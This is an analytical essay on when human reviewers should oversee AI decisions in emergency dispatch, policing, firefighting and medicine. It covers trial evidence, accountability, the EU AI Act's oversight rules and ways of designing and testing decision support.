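Callers often don't realize that someone's heart has stopped, and the dispatcher has to recognize it from their description. In Copenhagen, software transcribed emergency calls as they happened and looked for signs of cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) is a randomized trial of its alerts. The software flagged 5,242 of 169,049 calls, and dispatchers saw the alert for a random half of those flagged.

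On its own, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers working without alerts recognized 77.5%. It also raised about 26 false alarms per 1,000 calls without a cardiac arrest, compared with 4 for the dispatchers. Despite the software's higher detection rate, its alerts made no significant difference.

| Flagged calls | With alert | Without alert |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 2,581 | 2,661 |
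| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognized by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

One reason is that most correct alerts were redundant, since dispatchers in the group without alerts missed only 32 of the 336 arrests. Another may be that only about one alert in eight was right. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the software also gave no reason for its predictions, so a dispatcher couldn't tell a correct alert from a false one by reading it.

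For these alerts, *a* was 0.12, and the dispatchers failed to act on 22 of the 318 correct ones, so *f* was about 0.07. They had to dismiss only about 1% of the false alerts to make fewer mistakes than they would have by following every alert, and they surely dismissed far more. But this again treats every mistake as equal. Each of the 22 was a person whose heart had stopped, while a false alert might at worst lead a bystander to start chest compressions on somebody who didn't need them. If the software had handled flagged calls alone, it would have treated all 22 as cardiac arrests, along with more than 2,200 calls about something else. That is about 100 false alarms for each extra arrest recognized, which some services might accept and others would consider a waste of ambulances.

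Seattle uses software from the same Danish company, Corti, for nearly the opposite purpose. It prompts dispatchers to send callers with minor problems to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the live prompts began in December 2023 and that calls sent to the nurse line rose by 32%, though Corti had announced 50%. Dispatchers may ignore the prompts without penalty. Michael Sayre, the fire department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped the prompts would reduce the differences in how often dispatchers used the nurse line, but they didn't. He still said that the system had proved it could work and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls.

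A wrong prompt in Seattle can do more harm than a false alert in Copenhagen, because Seattle's normal ambulance deadlines don't apply to callers on the nurse line, and some may wait for hours. A wrong diversion can be dangerous whether or not software prompted it. In 2022, before the prompts existed, a dispatcher sent a retiree named Pamela Hogan to the line. She waited more than 10 hours and was later found dead at home.

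It isn't known whether Seattle's dispatchers correct the software's errors or add to them. The fire department told Beekman that it had no measures of the effect on callers, and the city wasn't tracking how long diverted callers waited for ambulances. The 32% increase could equally mean that dispatchers had been sending ambulances to many people who didn't need them or that they now turn away people who do.

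In September 2026, city council members examined the program, and one of them said "Humans must be in the loop," according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, confirmed that dispatchers already make the final decision, but he also acknowledged a gap in oversight. FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reports that officials were considering tracking the waits, which would do more than another promise to keep humans in the loop. According to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), the city technology officer who warned of bias in 2019 had also recommended, apparently with little result, that the department plan to share details of its AI work with the public.

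### Police who rarely change the score

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police fill in a questionnaire, and software called VioGén rates the risk that the man will attack her again. The rating largely determines how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the rating if they think it is too low. In 2022 the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported that officers kept the software's rating in about 95% of cases.

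Because the officers keep 95% of the software's ratings, they can correct at most 5 in 100, even if every change is right, and any other errors stand. The 95% figure alone doesn't prove that the officers are careless. If the software were right 95% of the time and they changed only the wrong ratings, they would also keep 95%.

In 2024 The New York Times reported on an official review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had rated, 55 of whom had a rating of negligible or low risk. The score could still be useful, because most women get low ratings. If 85% of women are in the two lowest groups, for example, a woman in those groups is about a fifth as likely to be killed as a woman rated higher, and more than half of the deaths are in the low groups because so many women are there.

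It also shows how hard the officers' task is. Killings are so rare that almost every woman with a low rating survives, whether or not an officer raises it. Officers therefore get almost no feedback that could teach them which low ratings to distrust, so their intuition fails the second of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. To find out whether they add anything, Spain could compare women with the same answers on the questionnaire and check whether those whose rating an officer raised suffered more violence later. The extra protection would hide some of the difference, since it is meant to prevent that violence. (Fear of blame may also affect how willing officers are to depart from a score, which is a later subject.)

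### Whether to remove the person

The formula supports letting the AI decide alone when it is accurate enough. The ratio needed grows without limit as accuracy rises, reaching 99 at 99% accuracy and 999 at 99.9%, and no reviewer in the studies above came near those figures. If a department knows that its software is that accurate at a task, each human review is more likely to do harm than good, and the department needs a reason other than accuracy to keep the reviewer.

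The usual reply is that average accuracy hides rare, severe errors. Suppose the 98% system makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and 19 of them cause 1 unit of harm each while the other causes 100, for a total of 119. A reviewer who corrects half of all errors but spoils 49 correct answers, causing 1 unit of harm each, reduces the expected total to 108.5. The review is worth having, even though the number of correct answers drops from 980 to 941.

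The review does more harm than good if the reviewer has less than about a 40% chance of catching the disaster itself. People can also cause disasters. If one of the 49 spoiled answers also costs 100, the loss rises to 207.5, far more than with the software alone. The Überlingen collision happened after one crew followed the controller instead of a sound automatic instruction.

The reply is a good reason to count severe errors separately, but it doesn't show whether people or the AI will make fewer of them. The Allegheny workers caught dangerous underestimates, but the nursing students in the Ohio State experiment did worst when the predictions were most misleading. If severe errors occur once per 1,000 cases, a fire department would need about 50,000 cases to see 50 of them, and most departments will never have that many comparable fires. Simulations can supply cases faster, but only for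 disasters that someone has anticipated.

Allegheny's programming fault suggests a better argument for keeping a human reviewer. A bad update or a broken sensor can suddenly lower a system's accuracy for every case. If the 98% system fell to 60%, the reviewer in the first table would go from losing 39 correct answers per 1,000 to adding 170. But constant review loses correct answers while the system is working normally. Assuming all errors are equally serious, it would do more good than harm only if the system were in its broken state for more than about 19% of cases. Checking a random sample of decisions would lose fewer correct answers, and reviewers could return to checking every case when the sample revealed a problem. This requires reviewers who can still do the job unaided, and a task in which errors show up soon enough to be noticed.

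## Who answers for a decision made with AI

Apart from accuracy, the usual reason for keeping a human reviewer is that somebody has to answer for the result. Suppose software at the burning house recommends sending a crew upstairs, the commander agrees, and the floor gives way and kills a firefighter. The family will want to know why the crew went in and whether anyone deserves blame. They may need money, and they may ask who had the right to risk the firefighter's life. People call all of these accountability, but not all of them require a person at the scene to make the decision.

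### Explaining, blaming, paying and deciding

A commander can explain the facts and reasons behind a decision in their own words, but memory is unreliable, as it was for the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire that didn't exist. Software can log every reading and score, though with a neural network the log may not show why the readings produced a low score. Afterwards an organization can combine the log with radio traffic and witness accounts, as public inquiries do. Explanation therefore depends more on good records made at the time than on whether a person or software made the decision.

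It is fair to blame someone only if they knew enough, and had enough control, to have acted differently. That could be the commander, or a chief who bought untested software a year earlier. Organizations can take blame too. In 2007 four firefighters died in a warehouse fire at Atherstone-on-Stour, in central England. Three officers who had commanded at the fire were charged with manslaughter and acquitted. Their employer, Warwickshire County Council, pleaded guilty to a safety offence and was fined £30,000. A bereaved family may well find that fine inadequate. If the penalty for the organization is too light, the remedy is to increase it rather than to blame a commander who had little control.

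Few commanders could pay much compensation for harm, so the employer or its insurer normally pays. It is harder to decide which organization should pay when a fire service has bought a faulty product. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report from the UK Parliament, argues that AI developers can far too easily pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent harm to be responsible for preventing it. A fire service that buys a flashover alarm can maintain the detectors and train its crews, but it is much less likely to discover that the developer simulated only fires that start on the floor.

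Authority is the right to make the decision, including how much danger to accept. The incident commander has it at the fire, but chief officers and the fire authority exercise some of it in advance. They would exercise more if they set a figure for how much a firefighter's death counts against a rescue. Someone at the scene would then need to decide only what they had left open. But nobody gave the vendor authority to decide, through a default setting, when a firefighter should risk death.

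### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines could cause harm for which no one could fairly be held responsible. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they control it. They know the relevant facts, can predict roughly what the machine will do, and could choose to act differently. A machine that learns in use keeps changing its behavior, so its maker can't predict what it will do and its operator can't inspect the rules it has learned. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that its traditional ideas of responsibility won't cover some of the harm they cause.

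Matthias infers too quickly from unpredictable errors that the risk is unpredictable too. A department that tests software on 1,000 past fires and finds 20 errors can't predict which future fire will produce the next error, but it can expect about two in every hundred. If it then uses the software, it has chosen that risk, much as it does when it buys breathing apparatus with a known failure rate. The remaining responsibility gap covers harm that no reasonable test would have revealed, and such gaps existed before AI. Nobody foresaw the backdraught at Blaina, and it is hard to see who in that crew deserved blame. Matthias's argument is stronger for a system that keeps learning, or that its vendor keeps updating, because the department tested a version that is no longer in use.

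In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for human control to prevent gaps in responsibility. Neither requires a person to approve each action. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what its use may cause, and must recognize that others may justly hold them responsible.

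An evacuation alarm that sounds whenever flashover is predicted fails the tracking condition if it can't factor in that the crew is two steps from a trapped tenant. A commander's approval of a danger score doesn't satisfy the tracing condition if the commander can't interpret the score. A chief officer miles away could satisfy it if they had tested the software, learned that it misses fires in closed bedrooms, and authorized its use anyway. The F-16 system that steers a jet away from the ground comes close to meeting both conditions without any approval, because pilots almost never intend to fly into the ground and the system's engineers know what it will do.

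The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. Five minutes into the house fire, two services with different values would give opposite orders on the same facts, and no system could respond to both sets of reasons. The tracing condition is open to abuse. An organization can name someone on a form and send them on a half-day course, and an auditor can check their certificate much more easily than their understanding.

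### The nearest person takes the blame

Matthias worried about harm for which nobody is responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that when responsibility is hard to locate, people often blame whoever was closest, however little control that person had. Her term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, though in her use the operator takes the blame and the technology is protected.

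One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris in 2009. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and left the aircraft to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. One of them kept pulling the nose up until the wings lost lift, a condition called a stall. The stall warning then stopped, because the measured airspeed had fallen so low that the computer treated it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. The airliner hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

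Elish found that public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to the automation that had deprived them of practice and then confused them. The pilots had the controls, and lowering the nose early enough and keeping it down would probably have saved the aircraft. Their error was serious, but it was not the whole explanation for the accident.

The legal consequences were clearer after a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. Uber had set the manufacturer's emergency braking to switch off whenever its own software was driving. It had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The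 remaining safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, but had been looking at a phone.

Uber settled with the woman's relatives within two weeks. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. The driver deserved some of the blame, but Uber had given one person a long monitoring task of a kind people are known to do badly.

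### An overseer with one option left

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel when software narrows their choices. They analyzed results from 274 volunteers recruited online. Each watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Six possible actions then appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI grayed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from, the same number on every flight. For the first nine flights, the AI was always accurate and left the correct action available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash.

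Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. Those with one option felt significantly less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ between the groups, so participants with one option didn't shift responsibility to the company. Whether they shifted it to the AI is less clear, because the paper's abstract reports no change but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one option and six.

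Only the one-option group made significantly better decisions, and that group also stopped feeling responsible for them. Cutting the choice from six actions to two produced no measurable gain. A fire department that grayed out every order except the best one might prevent mistakes, but its commander would only confirm orders and could not fairly take the blame for them.

Feeling responsible is different from being responsible. Nobody could have saved the drone on the tenth flight, yet people with two or more options felt more responsible for "the crash" than those with one. They may have been thinking partly of earlier crashes caused by their own mistakes. But if the feeling depends on how many options people have, a designer could restore it by adding a bad one. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". They also note that participants rejected all the actions in fewer than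 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't help.

The volunteers had no real drone and nothing at stake. An experienced commander might feel responsible for a crew's death even if there was no alternative, because the crew was theirs.

### Whom workers blame

Elish's argument implies that blame will fall on the person nearest the failure, but a September 2026 survey found something different. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) reports that TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment, polled 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Each worker read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake and was told, at random, that a person had written it, that AI had drafted it and somebody had reviewed it, or that AI had drafted it with no review.

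When the unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, 28% blamed company leadership, 28% blamed the safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. The combined share for leadership and the safety department was 56%, compared with 49% when a person had written the procedure and 39% when somebody had reviewed the AI's draft. If about the same number of people judged each version, the 7-point difference from the human-written procedure could easily be chance, but the 17-point difference from the reviewed draft probably isn't.

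So review seems to reduce the blame on the organization. Some of that blame may move to the reviewer, in which case a signature would protect the company by exposing the person who signed. The published figures don't show whether this happens. They suggest that workers see a missing review as management's failure, and consumers seem to think similarly. *Disconnected AI* (2025), from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, warns companies that consumers harmed by an AI system are most likely to hold the deploying company's directors, executives and managers responsible.

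Both findings are about opinion, and an employer doing its own investigation, or a prosecutor who needs evidence against a particular person, may reach a different conclusion. TRADESAFE's workers were also judging a document, which has no operator at the controls when the injury happens.

Among company leaders, 74% said somebody at their workplace independently reviews AI-drafted safety documents before use, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. The leaders may know of checks that others don't see, but safety professionals would be the people most likely to do the checking, so some of the reviews that leaders reported may not happen in practice. Only 18% of all respondents said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for an error in AI-assisted safety content.

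### The employer's duty in the UK

British law puts the main duty on the organization. Under *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999*, every employer must make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to its employees and to others affected by its work. The employer must review the assessment if there is reason to suspect it is no longer valid, or if conditions have changed significantly. An employer with five or more employees must also record the significant findings.

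An employer is responsible for a risk assessment regardless of who or what drafted it. If a language model leaves the gas cylinders out of a car workshop's assessment, the employer still has to answer for the inadequate assessment. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employees must also take reasonable care of themselves and others, and prosecutors can charge a senior manager along with the company if the manager's neglect led to the offence.

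The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, holds that existing law already covers AI, because the 1974 Act sets goals and leaves employers to choose how to meet them. Employers must assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. An employer that uses AI to assess the risks of a job must therefore assess the risks of the AI too. HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI. It is also funding or conducting research into how people in major-hazard industries perform when they hand some of their thinking to AI.

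The British law firm Ashfords takes a stricter view in *AI and health and safety*. Employers must appoint a competent person to help them meet their safety duties, and the firm concludes that AI "simply cannot be used as a substitute of human oversight". This requirement does mean that an employer can't hand its whole safety program to software and employ nobody who understands it. But the appointed person's role is to assist the employer, and the law firm's cited duty doesn't require that person to approve every decision as it happens. A fire service could employ competent people to test an evacuation alarm, set its limits and investigate its mistakes, and still let the alarm sound automatically.

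### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has a rule on human oversight, but it doesn't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output and disregard, override or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state.

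This falls well short of requiring a person to approve each decision. The article requires that only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for purposes such as law enforcement. For other systems, a human on the loop could be enough. The requirement for a safe state may be harder to meet. A robotaxi can usually stop at the curb, but software directing a crew inside a burning building may have no safe state to stop in.

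The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending out firefighters, police or ambulances, or triage emergency patients. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts would probably qualify. A tool that advises a commander already at the fire isn't obviously on the list. It might qualify as a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows that category to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes systems that only assist users or improve efficiency, which may give vendors a reason to describe a flashover warning as an information service.

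The same regulation postponed the rules. National Law Review reports that the date for uses on the high-risk list moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. EU lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. An emergency dispatch center in Europe therefore has about another year before Article 14 applies to its software.

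### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that they do harm. Green wrote that people mostly can't do what the policies ask because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. A government can still cite the human overseer as proof that an algorithm is safe. The policy then legitimizes a flawed algorithm, and the vendor and the agency can blame the overseer when it fails. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that case before the agency could use the algorithm.

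Seattle's triage software fits part of this description, since dispatchers had the final say but nobody was measuring what happened to the callers.

One reply is that Green is too pessimistic about human ability. The child-abuse screeners in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores, and people improved on AI in experiments where they were already better at the task. This evidence weakens the general claim but not the proposal, since an agency with a team like Allegheny's could present its evidence and get approval.

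In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) respond differently, arguing that watching individual outputs is only one layer of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single report, a system designer might notice that accuracy is falling across many patients and retrain the model, and a compliance officer might have the power to order the retraining. If the radiologist misses a subtle drift, someone with the whole month's figures may still catch it. The weakness is that the later layers act after a delay, so they mostly prevent future harm. Gaube and colleagues also concede that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which is much of Green's complaint.

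Another reply relies on the word "effectively" in Article 14. If nobody can oversee a system effectively, its provider hasn't met the requirement and shouldn't be selling it for that use. If enforced properly, the rule would keep flawed systems off the market. But a regulator would have to test whether overseers catch errors, and it is far easier to check that a manual mentions automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* notes that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, neglects how design and context cause the bias. Reminders to verify made no difference to Skitka's students, so awareness alone is unlikely to be enough. Until regulators test how well overseers perform, Green has the stronger argument.

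### What software should be allowed to decide

Accountability limits what a service should let software decide, though it requires a person at the scene less often than people tend to assume. It doesn't limit what AI can do, since a model predicts a floor collapse equally well no matter who has to answer for the order. Making someone answerable also doesn't reliably improve the decision. Holding pilots accountable for how they used automation, for example, had no significant effect on their errors.

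Once all the residents are out of a burning house, a fire authority could answer for an automatic evacuation alarm by testing it, approving it publicly, keeping the logs, paying for harm caused by its mistakes, and naming the chief officer who put it into use. But if the service has never settled how much danger a rescue justifies, someone has to make that value judgment at the fire when deciding whether to send a crew in, and the commander has the authority to do so. The commander also needs enough time and information to refuse the software's advice, because otherwise their only role is to take the blame.

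There is little evidence on how well organizations answer for AI's mistakes. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 reports for *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* and found none that tested accountability or redress after an AI error. They add that having a nurse at the end of a process doesn't show that the nurse's review was informed, timely or independent. A hospital could test its own arrangements by planting a harmless error in a simulated case and tracking who notices it, who has the power to correct it, and who explains it to the patient.

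Some people would object to software that sends firefighters into danger, even if the fire authority had made every value judgment in advance and was ready to answer for the result. They think such an order should come from a person who understands the harm it may cause. A firefighter may reasonably want it to come from someone who would have to face their family, even if the software would sometimes have chosen better.

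## Designing and testing decision support for dangerous work

A commander's freedom to disagree with software depends largely on what the screen shows and when. Researchers have compared several designs, but mostly with volunteers and hospital staff, so a fire service would have to extrapolate from their results. Some designs also take time that a commander may not have.

### Data without a verdict

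The mildest design only organizes information. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares giving pilots a finished recommendation, from which they reason backward, with giving them continuous support that recommends nothing and lets them reason forward from the situation. Pilots with continuous support thought more beyond the limits of the system. They also decided faster when it was combined with recommendations, though disruptions could undo the benefit. A commander would have to follow such a display from the drive onward, to avoid having to interpret it for the first time at a critical moment, such as when a window breaks.

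Data can sway a decision even when the system makes no recommendation. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), some clinicians ignored an AI's predicted outcomes and became surer of their own reasoning by justifying it. Clinicians torn between two plans used the predictions to choose. One compared the predicted risk of giving a patient diuretics with that of doing nothing, and took the figures as advice to give the drug. An undecided commander can likewise take a danger score as a recommendation.

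An explanation helps only if it is quick to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. A thermal image beside a warning of a basement fire might be quick enough to check, but a paragraph of reasoning probably wouldn't be.

### Asking for the person's judgment first

A stricter design hides the AI's answer until the person has given their own. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) with 316 volunteers, who spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle listed the symptoms and the rules for choosing a medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Some participants also had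 an on-screen timer showing a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle.

| When the advice appeared | Timer | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| With the puzzle | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| After the person's own answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Never | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| After the person's own answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

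(An inferior medicine earned half a point, and "flawed advice" includes both inferior and wrong recommendations.)

With the timer running, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice followed flawed advice less often but took 14 seconds longer. The two groups were about equally accurate, because following a mostly reliable AI was a sensible way to save time.

Whether a 14-second delay matters depends on the decision. If the risk of a floor collapse doubles every five minutes, waiting 14 seconds before entry raises that risk by only about 3%. But the same delay would use up nearly half of a 30-second flashover warning. A department could therefore reasonably ask for the commander's own forecast before an entry, but never before an alarm is given.

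People also differ greatly in how often they follow flawed advice. When Swaroop and colleagues divided participants on this measure, those who followed it less often scored higher than both the AI alone and people without it, while the heavier followers mostly did no better than the AI. In an exploratory analysis, answering first raised the heavier followers' accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55% to 70%. Participants' behavior in the first ten minutes predicted their behavior in the next ten, whereas personality questionnaires predicted it poorly, so a department could look for heavy followers during training. Giving advice only occasionally may increase overreliance. Without a timer, people who received advice on only some puzzles followed more of the flawed advice shown with the puzzle than people who always received it.

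Puzzles with written rules are much easier to check than most judgments about danger. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three ways of forcing them to think first all failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the methods that best reduce overreliance tend to be ones people find frustrating or cumbersome. An officer annoyed by a compulsory text box may type anything to get past it.

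### Criticizing a plan

Software can also wait for the person's plan and then look for faults in it. The Nairobi clinic tool did this with clinicians' notes, but the idea is much older. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a program that criticized medical technologists' work as they identified antibodies in patients' blood. Across four cases, technologists with the program made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than those without any support. They also tended to do better on a case that the program's knowledge didn't fully cover. The researchers thought this was because people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's criticism.

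That experiment compared criticism with no help. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020), a reissue of work from the 1990s, describes a pilot study with 32 certified technologists that compared criticism with automation. One version of the software completed parts of the analysis on request, while the other monitored the technologist's work and criticized it. Technologists whose software did parts of the work made 29% more errors than those whose software criticized. The study was small, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result fits the flight-planning experiment, in which pilots who drew their own routes noticed uncertainties that a finished route obscured.

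A critic doesn't need enough knowledge to do the whole job. A 2003 report from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defense research center, describes critics as well suited to open-ended work for that reason. A fireground critic might detect a bad plan from only the type of floor, the age of the last temperature reading and whether a second crew has arrived.

A decision aid that critiques plans needs a plan to work on, but commanders at real incidents mostly went straight from assessing the scene to giving orders. They would first have to state a plan over the radio, and the criticism might then arrive when the crew is already through the door. Late criticism is tolerable if the commander can call the crew back, but useless if flashover is 30 seconds away.

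AI feedback on people's reasoning is also a poor source of new ideas. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compares such feedback with AI recommendations about what to decide. Feedback generally led to more reflection and better outcomes, while recommendations took less effort and seemed to inspire new directions. An AI that only gave feedback would therefore have been of limited use at Grenfell Tower, where the commanders needed somebody to propose an evacuation.

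### Uncertainty, old data and the next reassessment

The evidence for displaying uncertainty and the age of the data comes more from past failures than from trials. The flight-planning program treated an uncertain forecast as fact, and the flashover model received zeros from detectors that had burned out. A display could at least show which detectors had failed and when.

A commander under pressure may find it more useful to know when the decision would change than to see an error bar. At the burning house, the ratio of the chance of a rescue to the chance of losing a firefighter fell from 500 on arrival to 10 five minutes later. If it fell by the same proportion every minute, it would reach the stricter service's limit of 20 just over four minutes after arrival. The screen could show that time as a deadline for reassessing the entry, and account for uncertainty by moving the deadline earlier.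 If the danger to the crew might be twice the estimate, for example, the deadline would come about 50 seconds sooner.

This is only a design idea, and it could fail if the software misjudges how fast the fire is growing. The software would then display a precise but wrong deadline, and the commander might relax until it passed. A service should add triggers that don't depend on a forecast, such as a detector failing, a crew not arriving when expected, or smoke that hasn't turned whitish within a minute of water being applied.

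Triggers can help people who have more time than a fireground commander. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a trial of CONCERN, an AI system that monitors hospital patients for signs of deterioration. CONCERN shortened the average stay by more than half a day and lowered the risk of sepsis by 7.5%. Monitored patients were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care, so some of the work went to another ward. On the fireground, nearly all of the work goes to the commander. A spoken check may take only a second or two, but commanders will probably silence a trigger that goes off every minute or requires typing.

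### Testing people and software together

No measure of the software's own accuracy reveals whether these designs work. In AI Frontiers, Morey, Rayo and Woods, who ran the experiment with nursing students, propose three rules for testing:

- Test the AI together with the people who will use it.
- Include hard cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and report each group separately.
- Don't rely on patching the failures a test reveals, because no test finds them all and patches can add new ones. Find out whether people can recognize an unexpected failure and recover from it.

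To see why the groups need to stay separate, suppose commanders judge whether it is safe to send a crew into each of 1,000 simulated fires, first without a tool and then with one.

| How well the AI does | Fires | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 800 | 640 (80%) | 736 (92%) |
| Moderately | 150 | 120 (80%) | 120 (80%) |
| Badly | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 (20%) |
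| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 866 (87%) |

In the third row, where the AI does badly, perhaps because the fire is hidden under the floor, the tool raises the number of wrong decisions from 10 to 40, a loss of 30 correct decisions. It gains 96 correct decisions in the first row. If mistakes in the third row are on average more than 3.2 times as harmful as those in the first, the tool does more harm than good, even though the bottom row would persuade most departments to buy it.

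Testers have to look for the bad cases deliberately, because a random set of 20 of these fires would contain no bad cases more than a third of the time. They can find candidates easily by running the software alone on past fires, and officers can then work through those candidates with the software. The department also needs to know how often each kind of fire occurs, or it can't weigh the rows against each other.

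Morey and colleagues concede that this kind of testing is slow and expensive. They are developing software to make it easier, so they have some stake in its adoption. They also report that every AI tool they tested had looked impressive on its own, which put pressure on organizations to deploy it. Their rule about patches still allows engineers to fix faults, as they rightly did with TCAS after the Überlingen collision. But an update may also change where the software fails. If it does, officers' sense of when to distrust the software becomes outdated, and the department has to test officers and software together again.

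### Adding alignment to the risk equation

Formal risk assessments often describe risk as a list of scenarios *s*, each with a likelihood *f* and consequences *c*. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, argue that this leaves out how well an AI system, its operators and their organization work together. They add a term for it, socio-technical alignment, or STA:

*R* = STA × {⟨*s*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ⟩}

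STA is above 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 lowers the risk, 1 leaves it unchanged and anything higher increases it. STA depends on three components: technical (such as whether operators know the system's limits), human (such as competence and trust) and organizational (such as training and safety culture). All three must be good for STA to fall below 1.

Flehmig and colleagues use the example of refueling a ship with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking gas will exceed the lower flammability limit in 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. A redesign adds one component that monitors the AI and another that checks its input data. By the usual calculation, the AI then misses fewer leaks, which lowers the risk. Flehmig and colleagues point out that the risk could rise instead if operators don't understand the monitor or if the monitor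 contradicts the AI.

They are right about that, but ordinary probabilities can express it. Let *m* be the share of dangerous leaks that the AI misses, *u* the share of its warnings that operators fail to act on successfully, and *d* the chance that the shutdown then fails. The chance that a dangerous leak ends in an accident is

[*m* + (1 − *m*)*u*] × *d*

If *m* and *u* are both 0.1 and *d* is 0.01, the risk is 0.0019. If the redesign halves *m* to 0.05 but confuses operators enough to double *u* to 0.2, the risk rises by about a quarter, to 0.0024, even though the AI has improved.

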